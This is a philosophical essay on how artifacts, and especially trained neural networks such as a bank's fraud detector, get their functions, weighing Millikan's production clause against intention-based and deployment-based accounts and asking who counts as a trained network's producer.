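This seems to exclude anything that has never worked. Griffiths's example is an old racing car with a tapered tail. The designer meant the tail to reduce drag, but neither it nor the tails of the earlier cars it was based on did so, because they all relied on a false theory about drag. Nothing like this can happen in biology, where selection depends on what traits actually do.

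Griffiths's solution is that a designer also selects among imaginary alternatives. The designer thinks of several tails and compares them in an imaginary environment made up of his beliefs. In that environment, the tapered tail does reduce drag, and it outperforms the others. Griffiths concludes that the tail did perform its function, but only in the designer's mind.

It is hard to see how this differs from an appeal to intention. The designer chose a tapered tail because he believed it would reduce drag, and most people would call that intending the tail to reduce drag. The selection theory can therefore explain the failed tail only by appealing to the intentions that Preston and Eaton wanted to exclude.

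One remaining difference is that Griffiths's theory requires the designer to choose among alternatives, while Millikan's argument does not. Christopher Robin may never have thought of anything except string. If so, his brake would have no function on Griffiths's theory, although it is no less a brake than if he had first considered and rejected a stick. Millikan's argument also avoids the awkward claim that the racing car's tail performed its function somewhere, because it allows the tail to have a function it has never performed. Griffiths mentions derived functions only in a footnote, where he sets them aside.

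Griffiths also lets one trait have two functions that depend on different histories. Suppose pigeon breeders select long tails because they wrongly believe long tails make pigeons faster. He says that the tail's function as an artifact is to make the pigeon fly faster, and that its biological function is to fool people into thinking it useful.

Koslicki describes a similar case in which somebody invents an amulet to ward off evil spirits and other people copy it for the same reason, but there are no evil spirits. No amulet has ever warded one off, so the copying clause cannot make warding off spirits its function. If people kept making amulets partly because wearing one is calming, calming the wearer is an amulet's direct function. Warding off spirits can still be its derived function, because each maker intends it. Koslicki takes the case to show that neither makers nor users always have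 the authority to settle what kind of thing an artifact is. That may be so, but an object can have two functions even if there is no single answer about which kind it belongs to.

Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, tries to combine intention and copying. Artiga thinks a good theory should allow new devices to have functions, and should also allow functions that nothing of the device's kind has ever managed to perform, such as warding off the evil eye. Theories based only on copying struggle with these cases. Theories based only on intention miss functions nobody is aware of, as when a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity. Artiga proposes that an effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if people have reproduced things of that type partly because of the effect, and if someone in control also designs, makes or intends to use the object for it.

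An ordinary can opener meets both conditions, but Christopher Robin's brake meets only the one about intention, so it is not a paradigm case for Artiga. For Millikan, either source is enough on its own, so the brake's function is as genuine as the can opener's, although the can opener has an additional one. Artiga and Millikan may differ mostly in emphasis, since Artiga defines only the central cases.

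### Do intentions owe their purpose to biology?

Millikan argues that a tool gets its function from its maker's intention, and that the intention gets its own function from evolved mechanisms. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) questions the second step. It disputes Millikan's claim, in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between biological purposes and intentional ones. The article allows that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly both have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful only because they have a biological function.

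The argument uses biologists' distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation of why a robin sings in spring might mention its hormones and the lengthening days. An ultimate explanation would mention the mates and territory that singing won for earlier robins. According to the article, a person's intentions are proximately purposeful, while the neural mechanisms behind them are ultimately purposeful. It concludes that the purposes of intentions do not reduce to those of the mechanisms, even if one accepts Millikan's account of derived functions.

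If we ask Ana why she is sharpening a small steel wheel, "to open cans" is a good answer, even though it doesn't mention evolution. Millikan can accept this, just as a chemist can accept "there was water on the road" as a good explanation of a skid, even though it doesn't mention water's chemical composition. We can explain what Ana is doing by her purpose without mentioning the history that, on Millikan's theory, makes it a purpose. To show that there are two kinds of purpose, and not just two kinds of explanation, we need a further reason to think Ana's purpose could exist without that history.

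Even if the article is right, the can opener can still inherit a function, because the article grants that intentions plausibly have proper functions, and the production clause requires nothing more. But the can opener may inherit its function for a different reason. If Ana's intention has a purpose that does not come from biology, her can opener could get its purpose from that one, on the principle that a thing someone makes in order to open cans is for opening cans. This principle, which many people would find obvious, takes the purposes of intentions for granted, and those are among the things Millikan set out to explain.

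The two grounds give different results in some cases. Suppose a person's double, formed by chance from scattered molecules, builds a can opener that jams. On Millikan's theory, the double's intentions have no functions, so the can opener has none either and isn't malfunctioning. If intentions are purposeful in their own right, and the double can have intentions, then it has made a defective can opener.

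Contraceptives are a more realistic test. Suppose a man who never wants children makes a condom for his own use. He intends it to prevent pregnancy, so that is one of its derived functions. But selection favoured the mechanisms behind his intentions because fulfilled intentions tended to help people leave descendants. By Roloff's requirements, the condom would therefore also have the function of helping its maker to leave descendants, and it would fail at this by preventing pregnancy. Millikan can accept this result, since her theory allows one item to have conflicting functions. Still, nobody would call the condom even slightly defective. If the man's purpose is his own, the function it gives the condom can be just to prevent pregnancy, which is the more natural answer.

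For most tools, it makes no practical difference which account of function we choose. Ana is not a chance double, so her can opener is for opening cans on either account.

### Which intentions, and how much success?

A maker's intention gives a product a function only if the maker intends the product to do something. If Ana had only wanted to practise her metalwork by making an object with a handle and a wheel, her intention would have been fulfilled as soon as the object existed. The object would then have no derived function of opening cans, even if it opened them perfectly. A maker's intention also gives no function to by-products, such as the sawdust from making a table, because the carpenter does not make the table by means of the sawdust.

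Makers often intend a tool to do more than the job it is named for. If Ana makes can openers to sell, earning her money is also a derived function of each opener, a later step in the same series of intended effects. A can opener that works but that nobody buys performs one of its functions and fails at another.

The person with the intention need not be the one who builds the object. Eaton notes that when one person designs a thing and another builds it, people who base function on intention usually count the designer as the maker. The production clause allows this, since the designer's intention guides the builder's work through drawings and instructions. One intention can also cover many objects. Koslicki mentions a baker who makes twelve cookies without forming a separate intention about each, and argues that the baker's intention therefore cannot explain what makes each cookie the individual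 it is. This is not a problem for functions, because all twelve cookies can have the same function.

Users can give part of an object a function by altering that part. Using an object without altering it doesn't give it a new function, but may affect the functions of later copies. For example, most drivers now use a car's cigarette-lighter socket to power accessories. If manufacturers keep fitting sockets because drivers use them this way, the sockets in new cars have the function of powering accessories, whatever the first designer intended.

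A maker's intention can give an object a function even if the object doesn't work and couldn't possibly work. In 2013 newspapers reported that a man named Ali Razeghi had built a time machine. Artiga points out that they doubted it could perform its function, but generally didn't doubt that it had one. The philosopher Amie Thomasson, whose view Koslicki discusses, is somewhat stricter. She holds that an artifact of a given kind must be the product of a largely successful intention to make something of that kind. On this view, Christopher Robin hasn't made a brake if part of being a brake is being able to stop a train.

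But the maker does have to succeed in making something, and in roughly the normal way. Koslicki imagines somebody who holds up a pen and announces, "Let this be a thermometer!" The announcement produces nothing, so it confers no function. She then supposes that the person uses a hook and string to hang the pen on a wall near a window. The intention has now changed something, but Koslicki still thinks the result is not even a defective thermometer. The production clause is compatible with her view if makers normally fulfill their intentions through some idea of how the object will do its job. As far as we can tell, the person with the pen has no such idea, whereas the designer of the racing car had one, although it was false.

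Millikan's theory does not specify how good the maker's idea of the device has to be, because it sets no threshold for how closely a process must resemble the normal one. A further question is whether an idea of how the whole device works is enough to give functions to parts the maker does not understand.

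## Is the engineer or the optimizer the producer of a trained network?

When Ana makes a can opener, she designs it and bends the metal, so she is clearly its producer. For the bank's fraud detector, the engineers decided what the network was for and set up its training, but the optimizer calculated every weight. Under Millikan's production clause, a product gets its functions from its producer, so the detector's functions depend on whether its producer is the engineers, the optimizer or both.

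Whether the clause applies to the engineer or the optimizer depends on what that candidate's proper function is, whether it produced the network, and whether it normally performs that function by producing things of that sort. Millikan's examples are animals, people and tools, so applying the clause to an optimizer extends her theory to a new kind of case.

### The case for the engineers

The engineers intend to have a network that flags fraud. By Millikan's argument about intentions, this intention has the function of getting fraud flagged. Such intentions normally succeed by leading people to make something that does the job. The engineers therefore do well on the first and third questions, for the same reasons Christopher Robin does with his brake.

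It is less obvious that the engineers produced the network. They chose the payments, the labels, the loss function, the learning rate and the architecture (the layout of the network's units and connections), and different choices would have led to different weights. But if one customer had recognised a shop's name and not disputed an honest payment, some weights would also have been slightly different, and that doesn't make the customer a producer of the network. Unlike the customers, the engineers guided the process by their intention. They chose settings they expected to give them a network that catches fraud, and if it had done badly in tests, they would have changed the settings and trained it again.

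Makers often leave the final form of a product to a process they do not control in detail. A photographer who chooses the lens, the light and the moment has taken the picture, even though the camera sets the colour of several million pixels. Whether the engineers produced the weights is a separate question from whether it matters that they do not understand them.

One experiment separates designing a network from adjusting its weights. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), large language models wrote the weights of a small steering network directly. The researchers ran four of these controllers, two repairs and two designed from scratch, on a real tractor without correcting any weights by hand, and all four steered it along the whole test path. The paper describes the language model as the designer, which finds a working structure, and gradient descent as the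 tuner, which can then refine all the weights. Tuning might change every weight, but the design would still have come from the language model, so the producer of a network can't simply be whatever last set its weights.

However, the bank's optimizer does more than tune a working fraud detector, because training usually starts from random weights. The engineers have a good claim to be producers of the network, but not to be its only producers. In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues take a similar view of scientific research that uses machine learning. They argue that human designers and algorithms both have roles, and that we can see this by looking at how people design and use models, not just at the models' outputs.

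### The case for the optimizer

The optimizer plainly produced the weights, but its function is harder to identify. An optimizer is a computer program, and it can get a function in the same two ways as other artifacts. One is from what its programmers intended it to do. The other is from its history, since Millikan holds in *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014) that artifacts can have proper functions if people copied them from earlier ones because of what those did. The optimizer may have a direct function of this kind, because programmers have kept reusing gradient descent partly because it lowers the loss.

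This function is relational. Roloff points out that tools can have relational functions too, as cameras and blood pressure gauges do. A gauge is for displaying whatever the pressure is, not a particular reading such as 120. Similarly, the optimizer is for producing weights that fit whatever data it receives, as scored by the loss function, rather than any particular weights. Millikan holds that any mechanism with the function of producing learning, whether by trial and error, imitation or reasoning, also has a relational function, because the behaviour it produces is supposed to depend in a set way on experience.

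In the bank's case, the 10,000 labelled payments are the adaptor, and the finished weights are an adapted device. This explains how a new set of numbers can be the proper product of a much-copied program. Millikan also says we should describe functions as generally as possible. The optimizer does the same arithmetic whether the labels mark frauds or tumours, so detecting fraud can at most be what the optimizer's function amounts to in this case.

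A product inherits from its producer only the functions that go beyond making the product. If the optimizer's only function is to produce weights with a low loss, that function is fulfilled once the weights exist, and the network inherits nothing from it. Matching the labels would then be a function of the optimizer but not of the network.

One could reply that the weights bring about the low loss. In the model with a single weight, for example, each new weight gave an output closer to the target. If the optimizer's function is to get closer outputs, it does this by means of the weight, and the weight inherits that function. By the same reasoning, the bank's network would have the function of matching the labels on the 10,000 past payments. But the bank already has those labels, and it needs to know what the network is supposed to do with new payments.

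The optimizer plausibly has further functions that concern new cases. People would not have kept copying gradient descent if the resulting networks had worked only on their training data. They often judged these networks by how well their outputs matched the labels in separate test data, so producing networks that match labels on new data may be part of what the optimizer is for. But most users wanted matching labels for some further purpose, such as finding tumours or translating letters. The history of copying therefore also supports a more distant function, to give users networks that do what they want.

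| If the optimizer is for | the network inherits the function of |
|---|---|
| producing weights with a low loss | nothing |
| making outputs match the labels in the training data | matching the labels on the 10,000 past payments |
| making outputs match the labels on new data as well | flagging payments that customers would dispute |
| giving users networks that do what they want | flagging fraud |

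Millikan thinks most devices have a series of functions, so the optimizer could have all four. If customers disputed all and only fraudulent payments, the last two rows of the table would require the same flags. But customers make mistakes, so the network may have inherited two functions it cannot always perform together.

The network may also have functions that do not come from the optimizer's function. The function that Goldstein and Levinstein attribute to the weights, by analogy with natural selection, would come from the weights' own history, so the weights could have it even if the optimizer passed no function on to them.

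### A chain of producers

If the optimizer's most distant function is to serve its users' purposes, there may be no need to choose between it and the engineers as the network's producer. The post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a chain in which evolution optimized a human, the human optimized gradient descent, and gradient descent optimized a language model. On a view like this, the optimizer is an artifact that passes on purposes from its makers and users to its products.

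The post presents the chain as an observation about where purposes come from and does not apply Millikan's definition to it. Being optimized by something is a looser relation than deriving a function from it, since a product inherits only some of its producer's functions, so we would need to check at each link whether the function is derived. Millikan does allow for long chains. She describes mechanisms whose products have relational functions and in turn produce further devices with relational functions, "to any degree of nesting." Her examples are the mechanisms by which people form concepts and then beliefs.

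For the bank, the chain has three steps:

| Producer | Product | Function passed on | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved mechanisms for forming intentions | The engineers' intention | Getting fraud flagged | Millikan's own claim |
| The engineers' intention | The training run | Getting fraud flagged | Millikan's account of purposeful activities, extended to training |
| The training run | The network | Flagging fraud | The production clause, extended to networks |

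The table refers to the training run, not the optimizer program. The program may have been written by people who have never heard of the bank. If the engineers used it without altering it, they gave it no new function, just as opening a cocoa tin with a spoon gives the spoon no new function. But Millikan also assigns functions to activities that people carry out for a purpose, and running the program on these payments was such an activity.

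The last step meets Roloff's three requirements. The training run has the functions of producing a network and getting fraud flagged, and it is supposed to do the second by doing the first. Unless something went badly wrong, it also produced the network in roughly the normal way. The network therefore inherits the function of flagging fraud. It does so whether or not the optimizer program shares that function, just as the can opener Ana makes with her hammer is for opening cans even though the hammer is not.

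The optimizer would be a rival source of functions only if it also had functions that did not depend on people's purposes. Some producers do, as Millikan's example of a dog that brings its master the newspaper for a reward suggests. On her theory, the dog's habit plausibly has functions from two sources. The owner trained the dog in order to get the newspaper, while the dog's learning mechanism evolved because learned behaviour brought animals food and other benefits. If the owner stops giving rewards and the dog goes on fetching, the habit still serves the owner's purpose but no longer serves the learning mechanism's function.

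Gradient descent has no comparable history. People selected it for their own purposes. Matching labels on new data is the function that comes closest to making it a rival to the engineer, since some researchers may have chosen optimizers only for their test scores. Even then, the function would come from what those earlier researchers wanted. Their aims could reach the bank's network through the optimizer, alongside those of the bank's engineers.

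On Millikan's theory, the chain must also start with a direct function, but the copying behind that function need not be genetic. Millikan (2014), in *The Language-Thought Partnership*, recalls that she used to call proper functions "biological functions" informally, which led readers to think, wrongly, that she derived all of them from the selection of genes. The copying of optimizer programs can therefore ground a direct function too.

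A purpose inherited through a chain need not exist only in the minds of the people who gave it. A comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes original intentionality, which no other intentionality brought about, from intrinsic intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation, and suggests drawing the same distinction for purposes. On Millikan's theory, the network's function is not original, because it came from the engineers. But it does not depend on how anyone now interprets the network, because it is a fact about the network's history.

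The post also describes an alternative that doesn't depend on history, on which something counts as optimized for a purpose if assuming that purpose helps to predict its features. We could then say what the bank's network is optimized for without asking who produced it. A drawback, acknowledged in the post, is that gas particles that happened to spell out "1+1=2" would mean something. The bank's network raises another problem. If it has learned to repeat the customers' mistakes, we would predict its behaviour better by assuming that it is for flagging disputed payments than by assuming that it is for flagging fraud. The alternative would therefore assign it the purpose that fits the labels, rather than the one the engineers intended, whenever the two differed.

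### Where the chain could break

The engineers' purpose does not apply to every network they train. Suppose an engineer trains a network on the bank's payments only to see how fast a new optimizer runs, and plans to delete the network afterwards. Nobody intends the network to flag anything, so it does not derive the function of flagging fraud from that engineer, even if it would do so well. The network is like an object that Ana makes only to practise her metalwork.

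The chain can also break if the process goes wrong. If a disk fault overwrites the weights with arbitrary numbers, those numbers are not a product of the training run, just as a burn mark on a chameleon's skin is not a product of its pigment mechanism. Weights trained on the customers' mistaken labels, however, are still a product of the training run. Millikan notes that producers sometimes work in conditions that are not normal for them, as the optimizer does here, and that their products may then be unable to perform their functions.

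As in Roloff's discussion of addictive drugs, the process is close enough to normal for its product to have a derived function, because the optimizer adjusts the weights in the usual way and only some of the labels are wrong. If the engineers had accidentally loaded labels from an unrelated project, it would be less clear whether the result was a defective fraud detector or no fraud detector at all. Millikan's theory leaves borderline cases like this open.

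Another possible break involves by-products. A second comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a process that intentionally starts another process, which unintentionally gives rise to a third, which then intentionally starts a fourth. The comment compares intended and unintended results to legitimate and illegitimate children. Training might produce a network containing an unwanted search procedure with its own goal. If the search procedure contributes nothing to catching fraud, it is a by-product. The engineers' intention then gives it no function, and it could not pass their purpose on to anything it produced. This break would affect only that part of the network, and the network as a whole could still be for flagging fraud.

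### Many makers

So far we have treated the engineers as having a single intention, but real networks have many makers. Theories that base an artifact's nature on its author's intention usually obscure this by using the word "author", which, as Koslicki explains, covers designers, inventors, builders and anyone else in some sense responsible for creating the artifact. A chapter in *Doing Things with Things* recognises that such theories need an account of collective intentions, but sets the issue aside and treats "the designer" as a role that one person or many might fill. That is reasonable for asking whether a designer's intention can ever be enough, but it does not help when the people who fill the role want different things.

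Someone can contribute to a network without being one of its makers. The bank's customers supplied the labels by disputing payments, but they did so to get their money back, and the network was not their means of doing that. Their disputes are input to the training. Similarly, Millikan prefers to count the empty snail shell that a hermit crab lives in as input or as a supporting condition, not as part of the crab's own system, because crabs use the shells but take no part in producing them.

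If the bank had instead paid people to read the payments and mark the frauds, they would have been closer to makers, because they would have been following the project's instructions. But they would not have needed to share its aim or even know there was a network. Similarly, a worker who cuts steel wheels all day may not know that they are for can openers, but the can openers still get their function from the designer's intention.

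Conflicts between the people in charge are harder to deal with. Suppose two managers commissioned the bank's network, and both helped choose the training data. The head of security wants it to flag fraud. The head of customer service wants fewer disputes, so she wants it to flag any payment that a customer is likely to dispute, fraudulent or not. Their aims differ on the 40 past payments that were either fraudulent or disputed but not both.

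Under the production clause, the two managers' different intentions can each give the network a function, provided both guided the work. The two functions conflict over those 40 payments. A network that matched the labels perfectly would do exactly what the head of customer service wanted, so the labels would not be mistaken relative to that aim. A manager who heard about the project and merely hoped it would reduce complaints would give the network no function, because that hope did not guide the work.

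Makers can also share an intention without sharing their reasons for it. One engineer may want to protect customers and another to earn a bonus, but if both set out to build a network that flags fraud, that is enough for a common function. Similarly, the LessWrong post *Teleosemantics!* treats the speakers of a language as a "sort of super-agent" because they share the subgoal of having accurate beliefs, whatever else each of them wants. The post adds that a word's meaning in this collective sense will always be somewhat vague, and the same is likely to be true of a team's intention.

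The shared intention has to be specific enough to settle the question we are asking. If the managers agreed only that the network should "stop bad payments", they gave it a function, but not one that determines what it should do with an honest payment that a customer will dispute. If they agreed that it should stop fraud, it should let that payment through, even if neither of them ever thought about such cases. A general intention can still cover those cases, just as an adding machine's function can cover two numbers that nobody has added before.

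Often one team trains a large language model to predict text, and another trains it further for a particular use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* mentions possible aims of this further training, such as writing medical reports, answering questions to the user's satisfaction or being agreeable in tone. The second team changes the weights, so under the production clause it is a producer of the changed model, much as someone who files a spoon's edge is a producer of the new edge. If both teams work for one company, the first may already intend its model to become part of a chatbot, in which case its intention extends to the later use. If a hospital adapts a downloaded model, the model's original makers may never have thought of medical reports, but the adapted model can still get the function of writing them from the hospital's staff.

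Even one team's aims can conflict. A team may want its model to be both agreeable and useful without having considered which matters more. If a user asks whether a bad business plan is sound, the user may find praise agreeable, but a correct answer would be more useful. The team's intention does not settle which reply the model is supposed to give.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids having to identify a system's producers, which suits systems with many makers. It says that an AI system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its makers trained it only to predict text. But this definition also allows people who did not help make a system to give it functions. If a clerk at the bank notices that the fraud detector often flags payments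 made abroad, and starts using it to guess which customers are on holiday, then guessing who is on holiday becomes one of its deployment functions. Preston warned of this result, and the production clause avoids it because the clerk did not produce the network. If the clerk retrained the network to make better guesses, the clerk would be one of its producers too.

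## Can intention confer a function when nobody chose the weights?

The engineers' intention may give the bank's network as a whole the function of flagging fraud, but this does not imply that its parts have functions. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a simpler case, a thermostat in which a bent strip of two metals has the function of measuring temperature because somebody put it there for that purpose.

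The parts of a trained network are different. Suppose a unit in the bank's network becomes active when a purchase is going to an address the customer has never used, and its activity makes the network more likely to flag the payment. Nobody put the unit there, and the engineers don't know it exists. It took on this role during training because, in the bank's data, thieves often had goods sent to new addresses.

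### The argument from ignorance

Hurshman's *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, which rejects this conclusion, Hurshman's reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The argument can be set out as follows:

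1. A maker's intention gives a component a function only if the maker has beliefs about how that component works.
2. The engineers of an opaque network have no such beliefs about its components.
3. Therefore, the engineers' intention gives those components no functions.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. But it doesn't count against the intended function of the whole network, because the engineers know what the network is supposed to do and have reasons to expect it to work. It also leaves open whether the components get functions from some other source, such as training.

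The second premise needs some care, because engineers understand the training process well. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the transparent process of training a network from the opaque network that results. Students in a first machine learning class often write their own training code, and how it changes the weights is not mysterious. But nobody can survey all the factors that govern what the trained network does.

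Engineers understand some of the parts even in the finished network. They chose the architecture, so they know that the last unit gives the score used to decide whether to flag a payment. That unit has an intended function, just as the wheel of Ana's can opener does. The second premise is true only of parts like the address unit, which acquired their roles during training.

The first premise fits an old view of making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard definition of artifacts to Aristotle. He held that a crafted thing originates in its form in the maker's mind, but the detailed form of a trained network was never in anyone's mind.

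Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's *Technical Functions* (2010) offers a modern theory with similar requirements. It starts from use plans, which are series of actions for reaching a goal with an object. The use plan for Ana's can opener is to clamp it to the rim of the tin and turn the handle. Roughly, a person can ascribe the function of cutting lids to the can opener if they believe, with good grounds, that it can cut lids and that the plan works partly for that reason. Whoever developed the plan must also have chosen the can opener for that capacity and told others about the plan. The address unit meets none of these conditions. Nobody has beliefs about what it can do, and nobody chose it for its capacity.

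However, Houkes and Vermaas's theory is about when people may ascribe a function, and one could accept it and still think that a thing can have a function that nobody is yet in a position to ascribe. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, asks what it means to say that an artifact "has" a function at all, and observes that engineers assume that the artifacts they make and all their components have functions. This assumption is safe for a radio, because somebody chose every part, but it needs another basis for a network whose weights nobody chose.

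The first premise also has an odd consequence if later beliefs count. Suppose a researcher examines the network next year and finds the address unit. If an intention can give a part a function only through beliefs about that part, the unit might acquire its function on the day the researcher tells the engineers about it. But the researcher would claim to have discovered a function the unit already had.

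### Does Millikan's theory require these beliefs?

Millikan's production clause concerns only how the producer normally brings about its effect. It does not mention beliefs. The chameleon's pigment mechanism has none, and its patterns still have derived functions. A person's beliefs about the parts therefore matter only if people normally need them to fulfil their intentions.

People often fulfill their intentions by starting a process they trust but do not understand in detail. They baked bread with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. An owner who trains a dog to fetch the newspaper changes connections in the dog's brain, and may never have heard of a synapse. Because intentions have regularly succeeded in this way, it is normal in Millikan's historical sense.

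Makers usually have some idea of how their product will do its job, unlike the person who hung up a pen as a thermometer. The bank's engineers expect training to find patterns that distinguish frauds from honest payments, and they chose a network with many internal units partly because training can turn those units into detectors of useful features. This idea is general enough to cover the address unit without mentioning addresses.

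The unit can then get its function in much the same way as a chameleon's pattern does. The training run has the relational function of producing units that respond to whatever features of payments indicate fraud. A new address is one of those features in the bank's data, so, given those data, the run has the adapted function of producing a unit that responds to new addresses, as a step towards getting fraud flagged. The unit can inherit the functions that come after its own production, which are to signal a new address and thereby help to catch a fraud.

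The engineers' ignorance is a bigger problem for parts that do nothing. Suppose the same training run produced, in the same way, another unit whose weights are so small that it never affects the score. We could call this idle unit a failed part, which is supposed to help flag fraud but doesn't, or a leftover, like sawdust.

Ana's intention determines whether something is a failed part of her can opener or just a leftover. If the wheel is too soft to cut a lid, it is a failed part, because she included it to cut lids. The metal shavings on her bench are leftovers. The engineers wanted training to produce some useful units, but they did not expect every unit to be useful, and they had no particular job in mind for the idle one. On Millikan's theory, then, their intention can give functions to parts despite their ignorance. But because of that ignorance, the intention alone cannot specify what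 a given part is supposed to do, and for the idle unit there may be no answer.

### Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects the first premise without relying on Millikan. It gives deployment functions to components as well as to whole systems. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. The bank uses its network to flag fraud, and the address unit contributes to this by signalling new addresses, so signalling new addresses is the unit's function. This account requires the bank to have a purpose for the whole network, but nobody has to know that the unit exists.

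The main example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures, which resist fracture. The Romans had no conception of any of this. According to the abstract, forming the plates was nevertheless the minerals' function, because it contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Jackson and colleagues (2017), whose geological study the abstract cites, attribute the minerals to reactions between water and rock. If so, the Romans did not put the minerals into the concrete themselves, just as the engineers did not put the address unit into the network. Both groups started a process that produced a useful part.

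The example shows that it can be natural to give a function to a part its makers knew nothing about, but the part's contribution may not be enough to explain why. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, the minerals in later harbours would have a direct function under Millikan's copying clause, as do the well-balanced tools that Griffiths describes. To separate contribution from copying, we have to imagine the first pier anyone built with this concrete. The minerals helped it to last, but its builders had no earlier success to copy and no reason to expect such a process. Saying that the builders were lucky seems at least as natural as saying that the minerals were for forming plates.

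The bank's engineers are in a better position than those builders. They run the training to get useful internal parts, even though they cannot predict which ones they will get. The address unit is the sort of part they hoped for, so its usefulness isn't just luck.

### Can a component fail at its deployment function?

Cummins's definition leaves no room for malfunction. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* claims that deployment functions allow for it. The system is supposed to do what people intend it to do, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning. If the component's function is to carry information about something, this failure is a misrepresentation.

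This works well for occasional failures. Suppose a shop writes "12 Mill St" where the customer's records have "12 Mill Street", and the address unit becomes active. The unit is supposed to signal new addresses, and this address is not new, so the signal is an error. It would be an error even if false alarms outnumbered correct signals, because only the unit's correct signals help to catch frauds.

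But we could also say that the unit detects new addresses by detecting text that does not match the records. If its function is to signal unmatched text, its response to "12 Mill St" is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a related problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. When someone sees a dog, the causes of the resulting brain activity include the dog, the pattern of light it reflects and the image on the retina, and it is unclear why the activity should represent one of these rather than another. Functions are supposed to help us choose. But the address unit helps catch fraud both by signalling unmatched text and by signalling new addresses, so its deployment function does not determine which of these it represents without a further rule. Theories based on training face a version of the same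 problem, since training rewarded the unit for both.

The account has more trouble with total failure, because a component that has never contributed anything has no characteristic contribution to fall short of. We might compare it with other components, as Hughes (2009) does in *An artifact is to use* by defining malfunction as being incapable of performing as well as "normal" tokens of the same type. If the bank runs copies of its network on fifty machines and a memory fault disables the address unit on one of them, we can compare that unit with those on the other 49. If there is only one machine, we can compare the unit with its own earlier performance. Neither comparison helps with a unit that has never worked in any copy.

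This is a minor problem for units like the idle one, since nobody meant them to do anything. It would be a bigger problem for a part the engineers designed themselves. For example, they might have added a unit to signal payments in foreign currency but connected it wrongly, so that it has never worked. Like Christopher Robin's brake, the unit is for something it has never done. The account could handle this case by treating the unit as a small system in its own right, which the engineers designed to signal foreign currency, but that reply is not available for learned units.

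### Does the account find too many functions?

The deployment account faces the objection that Griffiths raised about car parts, since it seems to count accidental contributions as functions. Suppose a programming error makes the bank's software read every payment in yen as zero, and the network never flags payments of zero. All the bank's payments in yen happen to be honest, so the error prevents some false alarms, and the faulty line of code contributes to the network's purpose. The deployment account therefore implies that the line's function is to read yen payments as zero, and that correcting it would break a working part.

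Most people would say that the faulty line happens to help. Requiring a characteristic contribution doesn't exclude the line, because it makes the same contribution every time. We could exclude it by requiring that the makers know about the contribution, which would bring back Hurshman's premise. We could instead require that the part is there partly because of its contribution. The address unit meets this second condition, since the optimizer strengthened its connections because doing so lowered the loss. The faulty line doesn't, because it would have been there whether or not it helped. But with this condition, the deployment account could no longer make a component's function independent of its history.

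A component's deployment function can also change while the component stays the same. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* accepts a similar result for the thermostat, that the metal strip would seem to lose the function of measuring temperature if we used it for another purpose. When the bank's clerk uses the network to guess which customers are on holiday, any unit that responds to payments made abroad gains the function of helping with those guesses, and loses it when the clerk stops making them. Since the account ties representation to function, what the unit represents may change too. Even after examining every weight in the network, a researcher would need to know who was using it and why to determine the unit's function.

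### What interpretability researchers want to know

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts that functions based on history also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. It prefers deployment functions mainly because they fit the aims of interpretability research. It argues that interpretability researchers attribute representations to a model's internal states for practical reasons, such as predicting how the model will fail, reducing bad behaviour and building models that serve people better. They usually want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, whatever role it acquired in training.

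This is persuasive when the researchers are explaining a success. If a hospital adapts a language model to write medical reports, the staff want to know how the model gets a diagnosis right and may care little about the text its original makers trained it on.

An account based on deployment functions can miss units that matter for predicting failures. Suppose another unit in the bank's network responds to shops whose names customers tend not to recognise, and makes the network flag honest payments to them. The network learned this from the mistaken disputes. The unit contributes nothing to catching fraud, so it has no deployment function, and the account gives researchers no grounds for saying what it represents. Yet researchers trying to predict the network's mistakes would want to know about this unit first. The unit would have a training-based function, because matching the disputes lowered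 the loss.

Mechanistic interpretability may also have broader aims than the argument assumes. According to the abstract of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the field aims to explain how neural networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. That includes mechanisms that don't benefit the network's users.

### What the account gives up with history

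*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) defines standard teleosemantics by two claims, that representation depends on biological functions and that biological functions depend on history. It counts Millikan among the many philosophers who accept both. The deployment account keeps the link between representation and function, but it bases the functions of AI systems on people's purposes and does not require the components to have any particular history.

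Suppose a disk fault writes a perfect duplicate of the bank's weights onto an empty disk, and the clerk finds the file and uses it to flag fraud. On the deployment account, the duplicate and its address unit have functions as soon as the clerk starts using them. They have none on Millikan's theory, because the file is neither a copy of the bank's network nor the product of anyone's attempt to make one. The clerk's intention gives a function to the clerk's own actions, as with the person who opens a cocoa tin with a spoon.

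*The Concept of Representation in ML* uses the chance double of a person to raise the same question about AI. It asks whether representation needs the right historical origin or can also come from learning, design, stabilization and a part's role in a system. The duplicate file is a hard case for Millikan, since the bank could not tell it from the original and would want to repair it if it went wrong. But real networks do not come from disk faults, and any trained network has the history that Millikan's theory requires. That history also excludes the accidental contributions that the deployment account allows.

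### Choosing among saved versions

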